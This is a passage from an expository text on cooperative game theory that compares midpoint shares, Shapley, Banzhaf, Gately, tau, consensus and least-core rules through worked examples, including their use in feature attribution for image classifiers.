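There are practical reasons to use different rules for sharing revenue and sharing costs. Suppose two firms share a facility that costs 1 whether one or both use it, and the firm that uses it more has a weight of 3 against the other's 1. The weighted rule for dividing gains charges each firm 1 and then returns the saving of 1 in the ratio 3 to 1, so the heavier user pays only a quarter of the cost. The dual rule divides the cost itself 3 to 1, so the heavier user pays three quarters. Kalai and Samet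 recommend the weighted rules for sharing revenue and their duals for sharing costs.

Self-duality singles out the half share only among rules that start from the stand-alone values and divide the joint dividend in fixed fractions. Splitting v(N) equally is also efficient and self-dual, because the full group has the same worth in a game and its dual.

### The smallest worst-case error

Suppose player 1's true share is unknown but lies between 3 and 7. If we credit it with 5, we are wrong by at most 2. If we credit it with 3 or 7, we could be wrong by 4, and any other figure in that range has a worst-case error between 2 and 4. In general, the midpoint limits the error to half the surplus, and every other choice has a larger worst-case error. The same is true for player 2, because any excess we credit to player 1 comes out of player 2's share.

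This is a good reason to use the midpoint as an estimate, but it relies on our ignorance of the true share and gives no evidence about what that share is. If we learned that player 1 was responsible for at least half of the surplus, the possible range would shrink to between 5 and 7, and the same reasoning would give 6. Mazo is similarly cautious, calling it reasonable to weight all combinations of inputs equally in the absence of more information or justification.

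The recommendation also depends on how we measure error. If being wrong by a factor of two matters equally for small and large shares, the safest figure is the geometric mean of the bounds, which is √21 ≈ 4.58 for player 1 and √5 ≈ 2.24 for player 2. These add up to less than 8. A choice that is safe in one case also may not be safe across many. If one kind of member always deserves three quarters of a surplus of 4, the half share undercredits it by 1 per pair, or 100 over a hundred pairs.

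Finally, the argument assumes that each player has a true share of the surplus. If the division is only a matter of agreement between the players, there is no error to minimise.

### From two players to many

One way to extend a two-player rule to larger groups is to require consistency. If one player leaves with its share, the others divide what remains in a smaller game, called a reduced game. A rule is consistent if it gives them the same shares in the reduced game as in the original. The shares in three-player games then have to match those in two-player reduced games, the shares in four-player games have to match those in three-player reduced games, and so on.

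To construct the reduced game, we have to decide what the remaining players could achieve in smaller groups, including whether they could still work with the player who left. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1989) proposed a consistency property that lets the remaining players work with that player as long as they pay it what the rule would give it in the group they form together.

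In the running example, suppose player 3 leaves. Players 1 and 3 could produce 23 together, with a surplus of 13. Player 3 would get half of that surplus, or 6½, leaving 16½ for player 1. Player 2 could produce nothing with player 3, so player 2's value in the reduced game is 0. Under half shares, players 1 and 2 gain equally over these values, so player 1's final share must be 16½ larger than player 2's. If player 2 leaves instead, player 1 could produce 18 with player 2 and give player 2 4 of it, which makes player 1's share 14 larger than player 3's. All three shares must add up to 30, so player 1 gets (30 + 16½ + 14)/3 = 20⅙, its Shapley value. Hart (1994) states the general theorem in *The Harsanyi Value* that a rule that is consistent in this sense and gives half shares to pairs must be the Shapley value.

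Hart also describes a closely related construction called the potential. Last-in contributions usually don't add up to the coalition's worth, but they do if they are calculated from a suitable number for each coalition, its potential, instead of its worth. In the opening game, the single players have potentials of 3 and 1, and the pair needs a potential P for which (P − 1) + (P − 3) = 8. So P = 6, and the shares are 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 3 = 3. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that every game has exactly one such set of potentials, and that the resulting shares are always the Shapley value.

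Sobolev had derived the Shapley value in 1975 using a different reduced game, which averages what a group could achieve with and without the departed player. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) describes this version as particularly appealing because it does not depend on what the rule would allocate in a smaller group. Other assumptions about the departed player lead to other rules. In *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025), Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues start with an efficient rule under which two players gain equally over their stand-alone values whenever everyone else is a null player. They then add one of three consistency conditions, each of which leads to a different rule. Driessen covers a fourth rule, the prenucleolus, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible,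 then the next largest, and so on.

The table applies all four to the running example.

| What a smaller group can do with the departed player | Resulting rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with it and pay what the rule would give it in that group | Shapley value | 20⅙ | 3⅔ | 6⅙ |
| Nothing | Stand-alone value plus an equal part of the total surplus | 16⅔ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |
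| Work with it and pay its last-in contribution | Last-in contribution minus an equal part of the overcount | 23⅔ | ⅔ | 5⅔ |
| Work with it at its final share, or go without, whichever is better | Prenucleolus | 20½ | 3½ | 6 |

All four rules give 5 and 3 in the opening game, but player 2's share in the running example ranges from ⅔ to 6⅔. The differences can be smaller. In a three-player example of Driessen's where one player harms any group it joins, the Shapley value charges that player 20 and the prenucleolus 15.

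Consistency also works with other two-player rules, so it can't justify the half share. Hart and Mas-Colell obtain the weighted Shapley values from the same consistency property. If player 1 in the running example has a weight of 3 and the others have 1 each, the consistent shares are 25.15, 1.8 and 3.05. *Nonsymmetric values under Hart-Mas-Colell consistency* extends the result to rules under which two players make equal sacrifices or gains, each measured on its own scale. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* uses the condition in the second row of the table to extend proportional shares from two players to all players.

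## Why half shares stop adding up with three or more members, and the repairs

Consistency is one way to extend half shares to larger groups. A more direct way is to give every player its midpoint. In the running example the midpoints are 20, 3½ and 6, which add up to 29½, so half a unit of the 30 is left over. In the streaming example, where ten users paid 1 each, the midpoints of artists A, B and C are 6½, 3½ and 1, so the platform would have to pay out 11 after collecting only 10.

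### The size of the error

A player's midpoint is its stand-alone value plus half of every joint dividend in which it takes part. When we add up the midpoints, a dividend therefore enters the sum half as many times as its coalition has members: once for a pair, one and a half times for a trio, twice for a group of four. The total v(N) contains every dividend exactly once, so

sum of midpoints = v(N) + Σ (|S|/2 − 1) d(S), summed over every coalition S of two or more players.

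The factor in brackets is 0 for pairs, ½ for trios and 1 for groups of four. In the running example, only the trio contributes, adding ½ × (−1) = −½. In the streaming example, the two users who played all three artists create a trio dividend of 2, and half of that is the extra 1. The error can be much larger with more players. If ten players produce 1 together and nothing in any smaller group, each midpoint is ½ and the midpoints sum to 5 instead of 1.

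If all joint dividends come from pairs, the midpoints add up exactly to the total. This happens in Delbianco and Tohmé's phone-price model, where the pessimistic bounds sum to 0.565 and the optimistic bounds to 1.435, giving midpoints that sum to 1.

For a single player, the gap between the midpoint and the Shapley value is

midpoint − Shapley value = Σ (½ − 1/|S|) d(S), summed over every coalition S of two or more players that contains i.

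The factor is again 0 for pairs, 1/6 for trios and 1/4 for groups of four, and it approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow. In the running example, each player's midpoint is 1/6 below its Shapley value. If no joint dividend is negative, the midpoint is never below the Shapley value, and sensitivity analysts use the midpoint as an upper bound on an input's share of the variance.

The midpoints can add up to the correct total even when individual shares are wrong. Suppose the trio of players 1, 2 and 3 has a dividend of 1, the trio of players 1, 2 and 4 has a dividend of −1, and all other dividends are zero. The midpoints are 0, 0, ½ and −½, which add up to v(N) = 0, but the Shapley values of players 3 and 4 are ⅓ and −⅓.

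### Spreading the gap equally

The simplest repair divides the shortfall or excess equally among the players. In the running example, this adds 1/6 to each midpoint, giving shares of 20⅙, 3⅔ and 6⅙, which are the Shapley values.

The repaired rule is the average of two rules that came up earlier as results of consistency conditions. The first, equal surplus division, gives each player its stand-alone value plus an equal part of the total surplus. It is also called the CIS-value, for "centre of gravity of the imputation set", where an imputation is an efficient division that gives every player at least its stand-alone value. In the running example, the most lopsided imputations give the whole surplus of 20 to one player, so they are (30, 0, 0), (10, 20, 0) and (10, 0, 20), and their average is equal surplus division. The second rule, equal allocation of non-separable contributions, gives each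 player its last-in contribution minus an equal part of the overcount. Averaging the stand-alone values and the last-in contributions gives the midpoints, and averaging the two corrections gives the correction that makes the midpoints add up.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal surplus division | 16⅔ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |
| Equal allocation of non-separable contributions | 23⅔ | ⅔ | 5⅔ |
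| Average of the two | 20⅙ | 3⅔ | 6⅙ |

Equal weights are a natural choice because each rule is the dual of the other. Van den Brink and Funaki (2009), in *Axiomatizations of a class of equal surplus sharing solutions for TU-games*, point out that the half-and-half average is the only self-dual mixture of the two. They also connect the weights to consistency. Suppose player 3 leaves the running example with 6⅙, and each remaining player, when acting alone, has a 50% chance of still being able to work with player 3 for that amount. Player 1 is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (23 − 6⅙) = 13 5/12 in the reduced game, and player 2 is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 − 6⅙) = −3 1/12. The two players have 23⅚ to divide, and half shares give them 20⅙ and 3⅔, the same shares as before. A different probability would lead to a different mixture.

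In every three-player game, the equal correction produces the Shapley value. Pairs cause no error, so any gap between the midpoints and the Shapley value comes from the trio's dividend d. Because all three players belong to the trio, each midpoint is too high by d/6, and their sum is too high by d/2. Taking a third of d/2 from each player removes exactly this excess. Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, state the same result as an average of the two older rules.

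With four players the proof fails, because a three-player coalition leaves one player out. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 together create a dividend of 1, and player 4 is a null player. The midpoints are ½, ½, ½ and 0, which sum to 1½. The equal correction subtracts ⅛ from each player, leaving players 1, 2 and 3 with ⅜ each and player 4 with −⅛, even though player 4 contributed nothing to the surplus. The Shapley value gives ⅓ to each of the first three players and 0 to player 4.

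When s players out of n create a dividend of 1, this rule subtracts (s − 2)/2n from each outsider's share. The deduction is zero for pairs and grows with s, until the coalition is the full group and there are no outsiders. If nine players out of ten create the dividend, the tenth loses 0.35, and each of the nine gets 0.15 instead of one ninth.

This charge is easier to understand in terms of arrivals. Chameni Nembua (2010), in *Linear efficient and symmetric values for TU-games*, proves that every efficient, symmetric and linear rule is a version of the order-of-arrival method. (A linear rule is additive and also scales with the worths.) The newcomer takes a multiple of what its arrival adds, and the players already there share the rest equally. The multiple can depend only on how many players are present. For the Shapley value it is always 1. For the equal correction with four players, the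 last to arrive takes 1½ times what it adds, and the extra half comes equally from the other three. In the game above, player 4 is one of those three in three quarters of the orders and loses 1/6 each time, which averages ⅛ over all orders.

One could try to rescue the average with unequal weights. In the single-trio game, two thirds of equal surplus division plus one third of its counterpart gives the Shapley value. But the right weights change from game to game, and some games have none. Dragan and colleagues construct an example with four players who achieve nothing alone and 3 together:

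| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0 |
| {1,3} and {2,3} | 1 |
| {1,4} and {2,4} | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 |
| Every other trio | 2 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 3 |

Players 1 and 3 have the same stand-alone value, 0, and the same last-in contribution, 1. Equal surplus division gives each ¾ and its counterpart gives each ½, so any mixture of the two rules also gives them equal shares. Their Shapley values differ, at ⅔ and ½, because player 1 contributes more in pairs.

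A third rule supplies the missing information by crediting each player with v(N) minus half the combined worth of the three pairs that exclude the player, and then making an equal correction. In this game it gives the players ¾, ¾, ¼ and 1¼. The plain average of all three rules is the Shapley value in every four-player game, including this one. But this average uses the worth of every coalition, so it saves no work. Correcting the midpoints equally needs only the 2n + 1 worths that determine them, but with four or more players, those worths aren't enough to determine the Shapley value.

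### Scaling between the bounds

An equal correction can push a player outside its own bounds. The null player's stand-alone value and last-in contribution are both 0, and it still ended up with −⅛. A proportional correction avoids this by moving every player the same fraction of the way from its stand-alone value to its last-in contribution:

share of player i = v({i}) + λ × (last-in contribution − v({i})),

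where λ is the total surplus divided by the sum of all players' distances between the two bounds. In the running example the distances are 20, 7 and 12, so λ = 20/39. That is slightly more than one half, and the shares are about 20.26, 3.59 and 6.15. A player whose two bounds are equal gets exactly that amount.

This division is the Gately value, after Dermot Gately, who proposed it in 1974, with a bargaining argument, for sharing the gains from regional cooperation in planning electric power. Gilles and Mallozzi (2023), in *Gately Values of Cooperative Games*, explain it through a player's "propensity to disrupt", which is the amount the others would together lose if the player left, divided by the amount the player would lose. A player with a high ratio can do the others a lot of damage while losing little itself. The Gately value makes the highest ratio as low as possible, which in ordinary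 cases means making all the ratios equal. In the running example they all equal 0.95, while under the Shapley value they are about 0.97, 0.91 and 0.95. If each player received its midpoint, every ratio would be 1, because a player who left would lose exactly as much as the others, but the midpoints don't add up to the joint surplus.

The fraction λ is also one divided by the average size of the coalitions that create the surplus, weighted by their dividends. This is because the total surplus counts each joint dividend once, while the sum of the distances counts it once per member. If these coalitions all have the same size, λ is one over that size and the result is the Shapley value, as Gilles and Mallozzi prove. This covers games where only pairs create surplus, with λ = ½, and the single-trio game with its null player, with λ = ⅓.

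When coalitions of different sizes create the surplus, the common fraction transfers credit between unrelated groups. Suppose players 1 and 2 create 1 as a pair, and players 3, 4 and 5 create 1 as a trio. The average size is 2½, so λ = ⅖ and all five players get 0.4. The pair gets 0.8 in total and the trio gets 1.2. If we divided each group's surplus separately, each group would get the 1 it created, so the Gately value is not additive. The division is also outside the core, since players 1 and 2 could secure 1 by themselves.

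This can't happen with three players if each player's last-in contribution is at least its stand-alone value. The core's condition on a pair only caps the third player's share, so every efficient division between the two bounds is in the core. With more players, the Gately value is in the core only if no coalition creates more surplus, relative to its members' combined distances, than the full group does. In the five-player game, the pair's ratio is 1/2 and the full group's is 2/5, so the condition fails.

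The tau-value, which Tijs introduced in 1981, uses the same ceiling with a higher floor. It replaces the stand-alone value with the minimal right, Tijs's tighter lower bound on core shares. In the running example, the minimal right is 11 for player 1 and 0 for the others. The distances from floor to ceiling are then 19, 7 and 12, which add up to 38, and 19 units remain after everyone has received their minimal right. Each player therefore gets half of their distance on top of their minimal right, for shares of 20½, 3½ and 6. Players 2 and 3 keep their midpoints, and player 1 gets the half unit that the midpoints left over.

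An example from Gilles and Mallozzi shows how these rules differ. An object is worth 1 to its seller, 3 to the first buyer and 2 to the second. The seller and the first buyer are worth 3 together, the seller and the second buyer 2, and all three 3, because only one buyer can have the object. In the core, the first buyer gets the object at a price between 2 and 3, and the second buyer gets nothing.

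| Rule | Seller | First buyer | Second buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 2 | ½ | 0 | 2½ |
| Shapley value | 2⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ | 3 |
| Gately value | 2⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | 3 |
| Tau-value | 2½ | ½ | 0 | 3 |

The second buyer isn't a null player, since the seller could have sold to this buyer instead, and the Shapley value gives the second buyer ⅙ for that. The Gately value and the tau-value cap the second buyer's share at its last-in contribution, which is 0. The second buyer still affects the tau-value by lowering the first buyer's last-in contribution from 2 to 1 and raising the seller's minimal right from 1 to 2. The tau-value is probably better for predicting a market price here, because the second buyer has no way to collect a payment, but someone assigning responsibility for the outcome has more reason to give the second buyer some credit.

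### Compromise values in general

The Gately value and the tau-value both take a floor and a ceiling for every player and find the point between them that adds up to v(N). Gilles and van den Brink develop a general theory of such rules, which they call compromise values. An efficient point exists between the bounds exactly when the floors add up to at most v(N) and the ceilings to at least v(N). If μᵢ is player i's floor and ηᵢ its ceiling, the compromise value gives it

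μᵢ + (ηᵢ − μᵢ) × (v(N) − Σ μⱼ) / Σ (ηⱼ − μⱼ), with both sums over all players.

They require each floor to be no higher than its ceiling. They also require that, once everyone has received their floor, the floors in the remaining game are zero and the ceilings have dropped by the amounts received. A rule from Shan and Kang (2026), *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, shows how the second requirement can fail. It gives each player a fixed fraction of their stand-alone value and divides the rest equally. With a fraction of one half, player 1 in the running example first gets 5 of its 10. If we treated that 5 as a floor, player 1 would still be worth 5 alone after receiving it, so its new floor would be 2½ instead of zero. The fraction works as a floor only if it is 0 or 1.

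For any acceptable pair of bounds, the compromise value is the only rule with two properties. First, giving each player its floor and then applying the rule to what remains gives the same result as applying the rule directly. Second, when all floors are zero, shares are proportional to the ceilings. For the Gately value in the running example, player 1 first gets its floor of 10, which leaves 20 to divide and ceilings of 20, 7 and 12. The second property then requires dividing the 20 in proportion to those ceilings.

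| Floor | Ceiling | Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v(N) | Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stand-alone value | What remains if the others get their stand-alone values | Equal surplus division | 16⅔ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |
| 0 | Last-in contribution | Proportional allocation of non-separable contributions | 18.37 | 4.29 | 7.35 |
| Smallest contribution to any coalition | Largest contribution to any coalition | KM-value | 19.76 | 3.90 | 6.34 |
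| Stand-alone value | Last-in contribution | Gately value | 20.26 | 3.59 | 6.15 |
| Minimal right | Last-in contribution | Tau-value | 20½ | 3½ | 6 |

Four of the six rules give half shares to pairs, all except the two with a floor of zero. Timmer (2000), in *The Compromise Value for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs*, adapts the tau-value to uncertain payoffs and different attitudes to risk, and finds that it still matches the average over orders of arrival when there are only two players.

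In convex games, the KM-value, the Gately value and the tau-value coincide, because a player's smallest contribution and minimal right both equal its stand-alone value, and its largest contribution is its last-in contribution. A game is convex whenever no joint dividend is negative. In the streaming example, all three rules give the artists about 6.08, 3.08 and 0.83, compared with Shapley values of 6.17, 3.17 and 0.67. Artist C gets more under these rules because all of its dividend comes from a trio, and the common fraction of 5/12 is higher than the third that the Shapley value gives each member of a trio.

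Negative dividends make the choice of bounds more important. In Delbianco and Tohmé's retail model, the stand-alone values add up to more than the total variance, so they can't serve as floors. The KM-value exists in every game, and so does a compromise between the signed pessimistic and optimistic bounds, because every way of handing out the dividends lies between those bounds. In the running example, this compromise is about 20.24, 3.60 and 6.16. Like the KM-value, it gives a null player nothing, but it generally requires the worth of every coalition, so it loses the midpoint's main practical advantage.

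The two properties take the bounds as given, so they can't be used to choose between the rows of the table. Gilles and van den Brink conclude that no compromise value is better than the others in general, and that the choice depends on the application. This is reasonable, but it means that justifying a particular division requires justifying its floor and ceiling. Gately's bargaining argument is one such justification, though it makes more sense for power companies that can leave a negotiation than for the features of a fitted model.

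### Halving at every arrival

The consensus value of Ju and colleagues keeps the half share and applies it repeatedly. Players arrive one at a time, and the players already there (the incumbents) count as a single party. The incumbents and the entrant each receive what they could produce on their own, plus half of the surplus they create together. The incumbents then divide their part in the same way, treating the most recent arrival among them as the entrant, until only one player is left.

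If the players in the running example join in the order 1, 2, 3, players 1 and 2 are worth 18 together before player 3 raises the total to 30. The surplus is 12, so player 3 gets 6 and the incumbents get 24. Player 1 could produce 10 of this alone and player 2 nothing, which leaves a surplus of 14. They split it equally and get 17 and 7.

With three players, the result depends only on who arrives last, so each of the first three rows below covers two orders.

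| Last to arrive | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 2 | 18¼ | 3½ | 8¼ |
| Player 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Average (consensus value) | 18 5/12 | 5 1/6 | 6 5/12 |

Player 1 gets considerably less than its Shapley value of 20⅙. Ju and colleagues found that the consensus value is always the average of the Shapley value and equal surplus division, which for player 1 is (20⅙ + 16⅔)/2 = 18 5/12. More generally, if the entrant takes a fraction α of each surplus, the result is α times the Shapley value plus (1 − α) times equal surplus division. The result therefore ranges from equal surplus division, when the entrant takes nothing, to the Shapley value, when it takes everything.

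In the game with one trio and a null player, the consensus value gives 7/24 to each member of the trio and ⅛ to the null player, whereas the equal correction of the midpoints took ⅛ from the null player. The null player gains under the consensus procedure when it is an incumbent. If it arrives third, for example, the last member of the trio takes ½ and leaves ½ to the three incumbents. The null player takes half of that, because the other two incumbents could produce nothing without the missing member.

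Ju and colleagues defend such payments with the neutral dummy property, which applies to a player that adds exactly its stand-alone value to every coalition it joins. If we reward contributions, this player should get only that value. If all members have an equal claim to the group's resources, it should also get an equal part of the total surplus. The property gives it the average of these two amounts, and the consensus value is the only efficient, symmetric and additive rule that does so. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, makes a similar case for a guaranteed minimum, arguing that members of a society who cannot contribute may still be entitled to a share.

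The consensus value can also be derived from bargaining. Players bid for the right to propose a division, and the highest bidder pays its bids and makes an offer. If anyone rejects the offer, there is a 50% chance that cooperation collapses and everyone gets only their stand-alone value. If cooperation survives, the proposer leaves with its stand-alone value and the rest continue bargaining with no further risk of collapse. Ju and colleagues prove that risk-neutral players end up with the consensus value, provided that a coalition and a player who joins it are never worth less together than separately. Without the chance of collapse, they would get the Shapley value. The consensus value's even split between the two rules therefore depends on the assumed 50% chance, and a different chance would give a different α.

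The consensus value is most appealing in the glove game. One person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. A left-right pair is worth 1, and unpaired gloves are worth nothing. The core, the Gately value and the tau-value all give the whole 1 to the owner of the left glove, because either right glove can replace the other. The Shapley value gives that owner ⅔. The consensus value gives ½ to the owner of the left glove and ¼ to each of the others, and the left glove's owner would still get ½ if there were a hundred right gloves. Ju and colleagues consider this natural, since a pair needs one glove of each kind. But the consensus value would also give something to a player with no gloves.

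That is hard to accept in feature attribution, where analysts routinely include inputs that turn out to be useless. The phone-price model ignores two of its seven features. Since the total surplus is 0.435 of the variance, the consensus value would credit each ignored feature with 0.435/14, or about 3.1% of the variance. The front camera, which the model uses, has a midpoint of only 0.4%. Another problem is that, in the sale, the consensus value gives the seller 1 11/12, less than the 2 the seller could secure with the second buyer alone.

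### The midpoint, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf values also fail to add up to the joint surplus, but their sum is off in the opposite direction from that of the midpoints. A player's Banzhaf value is the average of its contributions to all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. In the running example, player 2 adds 0 when alone, 8 to player 1, 0 to player 3 and 7 to the two together, for an average of 3¾. The other Banzhaf values are 20¼ and 6¼, and the sum is 30¼.

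A member completes a coalition of s players only if the other s − 1 are already present. If each of them is present with probability ½, this happens with probability 1/2^(s − 1), which is the member's share of the dividend.

| Members | Midpoint, each | Shapley value, each | Banzhaf value, each | Midpoint, all members | Banzhaf value, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
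| 3 | ½ | ⅓ | ¼ | 1½ | ¾ |
| 4 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 2 | ½ |
| 10 | ½ | 1/10 | 1/512 | 5 | about 0.02 |

The Shapley column always adds up to 1. For a ten-member dividend, the midpoint shares add up to five times the dividend, while the Banzhaf shares add up to almost none of it. Feys measures how much of a rule's departure from the Shapley value is a move along the line towards equal division. With four players, this move accounts for about 38% of the departure for equal surplus division but only about 1% for the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf value differs from the Shapley value mostly in other ways.

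All three columns come from one formula. Suppose every other player is present with probability t. A member's share of the dividend of an s-member coalition is then t^(s − 1). Setting t to 0 gives the stand-alone value, 1 gives the last-in contribution, and ½ gives the Banzhaf value. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 1/s, the Shapley value.

The midpoint estimates this average from the two endpoints alone. That is accurate when a player's expected contribution changes in a straight line with t, as it does when there are only pairs. For larger coalitions the share follows a curve that stays low until t is close to 1, so the endpoints overstate the average. Adding the value at the middle corrects this up to a point:

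Shapley value = ⅓ × midpoint + ⅔ × Banzhaf value, if no coalition of more than four players has a dividend.

For player 1 in the running example, ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 20¼ = 20⅙. This weighted average is Simpson's rule, a standard method for estimating the area under a curve, which is exact for polynomials up to the third degree. A coalition of five produces a fourth-degree curve, so the rule is no longer exact and gives each member 5/24 of the coalition's dividend instead of 1/5.

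## The case for unequal shares, and for not dividing the surplus at all

The midpoint, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all give every member of a coalition the same fraction of its dividend. Some critics would give more to members who are hard to replace, or to members who contribute more on their own. Others would leave the dividend undivided and report it as a joint effect.

### Scarcity

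The glove game is the usual test of whether a rule should reward scarcity. Player 1 owns a left glove, and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. The worths v({1,2}), v({1,3}) and v(N) are all 1, and every other worth is 0. Each left-right pair has a dividend of 1, and the trio's dividend is −1 because the second right glove adds nothing.

| Rule | Player 1 (left) | Player 2 (right) | Player 3 (right) | Sum |
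|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ⅔ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Consensus value | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| Uncorrected midpoint | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The core has only one division because the owners of the two right gloves compete. If player 1 gave player 2 a tenth of the value, players 1 and 3 would get 0.9 between them, though they could make 1 without player 2. Player 3 would therefore offer to take less than a tenth, player 2 would have to match the offer, and the bidding would stop only when the owners of the right gloves earned nothing.

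The Shapley value also rewards scarcity, but less abruptly. Player 1 adds 1 unless it arrives first, so it gets 2/3. Player 2 adds 1 only in the order 1, 2, 3, so it gets 1/6. With a hundred right gloves, the left glove's owner would get 100/101.

The midpoint gives the right-glove owners nothing, as the core does, because both of their bounds are zero. But player 1 doesn't receive what they lose, so half of the value goes to nobody.

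Ju and colleagues defend the consensus value's ½ for each type of glove by arguing that a pair needs both types. This treats the two right-glove owners as a cartel bargaining as one party, although the worths don't imply that they have formed one. If a fourth player joins without a glove, the consensus value gives the left glove's owner 11/24, the right-glove owners 5/24 each, and the newcomer ⅛. Ju and colleagues suggest avoiding shares for players who contribute nothing by taking the set of players as given in advance, which is easier in a business partnership than in a model whose inputs the analyst chooses.

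The core's own difficulty is that it changes too sharply. With 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves, it gives every left-glove owner 1 and every right-glove owner nothing. With 100 of each, it allows any price between 0 and 1. With only 99 right gloves, it gives the right-glove owners everything. The Shapley value gives a left-glove owner about 0.54 when there are 101 right gloves and exactly ½ when there are 100.

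In feature attribution, redundant features play the role of the right gloves. For example, a model might need an applicant's income and either of two credit scores. The core gives both scores zero, which is correct if the question is whether removing one score would affect the model's output, but not if the question is what the model relies on.

### The least core in feature attribution

Many prediction games have an empty core. The least core is a substitute that always exists. It contains the efficient divisions that make the worst shortfall of any coalition as small as possible:

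minimise ε, subject to Σ xᵢ = v(N) and Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, use the least core to explain image classifiers. They study what they call contextual distractors, regions that lower the score for the correct class when added to the rest of the image, so that their last-in contribution is negative. In the least core, the rest of the image must receive at least its own worth minus ε, so a distractor's share is at most its last-in contribution plus ε. The Shapley value has no such cap because it averages a region's contributions, so it can be positive for a region that raises the score while most of the image is hidden and lowers it only when the rest is visible.

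To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog picture and on 30% of the cat pictures. They divided each image into 64 patches, treating the patches as players and the score for "cat" as the worth. On the cat pictures they selected, the marker raised a ResNet-50 model's score by 0.35 on average when the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat, and lowered it by 0.37 when those patches gave a lot. They then found natural distractors in ImageNet photographs, 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for a second model, ViT-B/16.

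| Region | Model | Shapley value | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker, per patch | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Red marker, per patch | ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor, whole region | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractor, whole region | ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Random control, whole region | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Random control, whole region | ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 |

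The Shapley value gave over 80% of the natural distractors more credit than the least core did, but this was true of only 33% and 41% of the control regions. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the image lowered the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still gave the fire 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85.

These results confirm that the two rules differ where the theory predicts. They can't be used to estimate how common such regions are, because Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that help in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. The least core also doesn't reliably detect distractors, since it gave natural ones positive credit on average. Anyone who already suspects a region can remove it and see whether the score rises, so the least core is more useful when nobody knows which region to suspect.

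Much of the difference also seems to come from which contexts count, rather than from stability. Nagarajan and colleagues tried averaging rules in which each of the other patches is visible with a chosen probability. Raising this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the marker's excess credit over the least core from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50, so an average that favours nearly complete images can be as strict as the least core.

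The least core usually contains many divisions, so someone has to choose one. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows how much this choice matters with a game of four useful players and two distractors. The useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and each distractor adds 5. A coalition also earns a bonus of 60 if it includes all four useful players and no distractor. The full group is therefore worth 50, while the useful players alone are worth 100.

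| Player | Shapley value | Least core, as the solver returned it | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Prenucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17½ | 13½ |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17½ | 15½ |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17½ | 19½ |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17½ | 21½ |
| Distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Worst shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

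A distractor destroys the bonus only if it arrives fifth, right after the four useful players. This happens in one of every 30 orders, so under the Shapley value the distractor loses only 2 of its 5 units. All three least-core divisions give the two distractors a total of −20. The useful players are then 30 short of their 100, and the distractors are 30 short of the 10 they could make together, so no division can improve the worst case. But the solver's answer gives one distractor a positive share and the other a negative share, although they are identical. The division with the smallest sum of squares does not reflect the differences between the useful players. The prenucleolus, which also minimises the next-largest shortfalls, has neither problem.

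The least core takes a long time to compute. In a 16-player game built from housing data, an exact method averaged over half an hour on the runs that finished within the one-hour limit. Kera and colleagues propose a smooth approximation, the entropic least core, that took about five seconds. It still requires the worth of every coalition, and sampling coalitions makes distractors harder to find. Across 60 artificial games, their method ranked the distractors perfectly when given every coalition, but its average precision fell to 0.86 when given a tenth of them. The marker experiment sampled only 6,400 of about 18 quintillion coalitions, so its least-core figures may be rough.

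The reasoning behind the core fits people better than it fits pixels. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core to credit creators whose work appears in a language model's context window, the text the model reads before answering. These creators have a reason to withhold their work if they are undercompensated. On a web-retrieval task, the paper's algorithms approximated the least core with about a tenth as many calls to the language model as alternative methods.

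Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, question whether the shares need to add up to the total, a property called efficiency. They cite experiments in which efficiency was unnecessary or even harmful, and propose rules without it, inspired by the least core. They report promising results on a test of how well the attributions rank features. But a ranking doesn't depend on the shares' total, so such a test can't show that efficiency is useless to someone who needs to account for a whole prediction.

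### Shares that follow size or role

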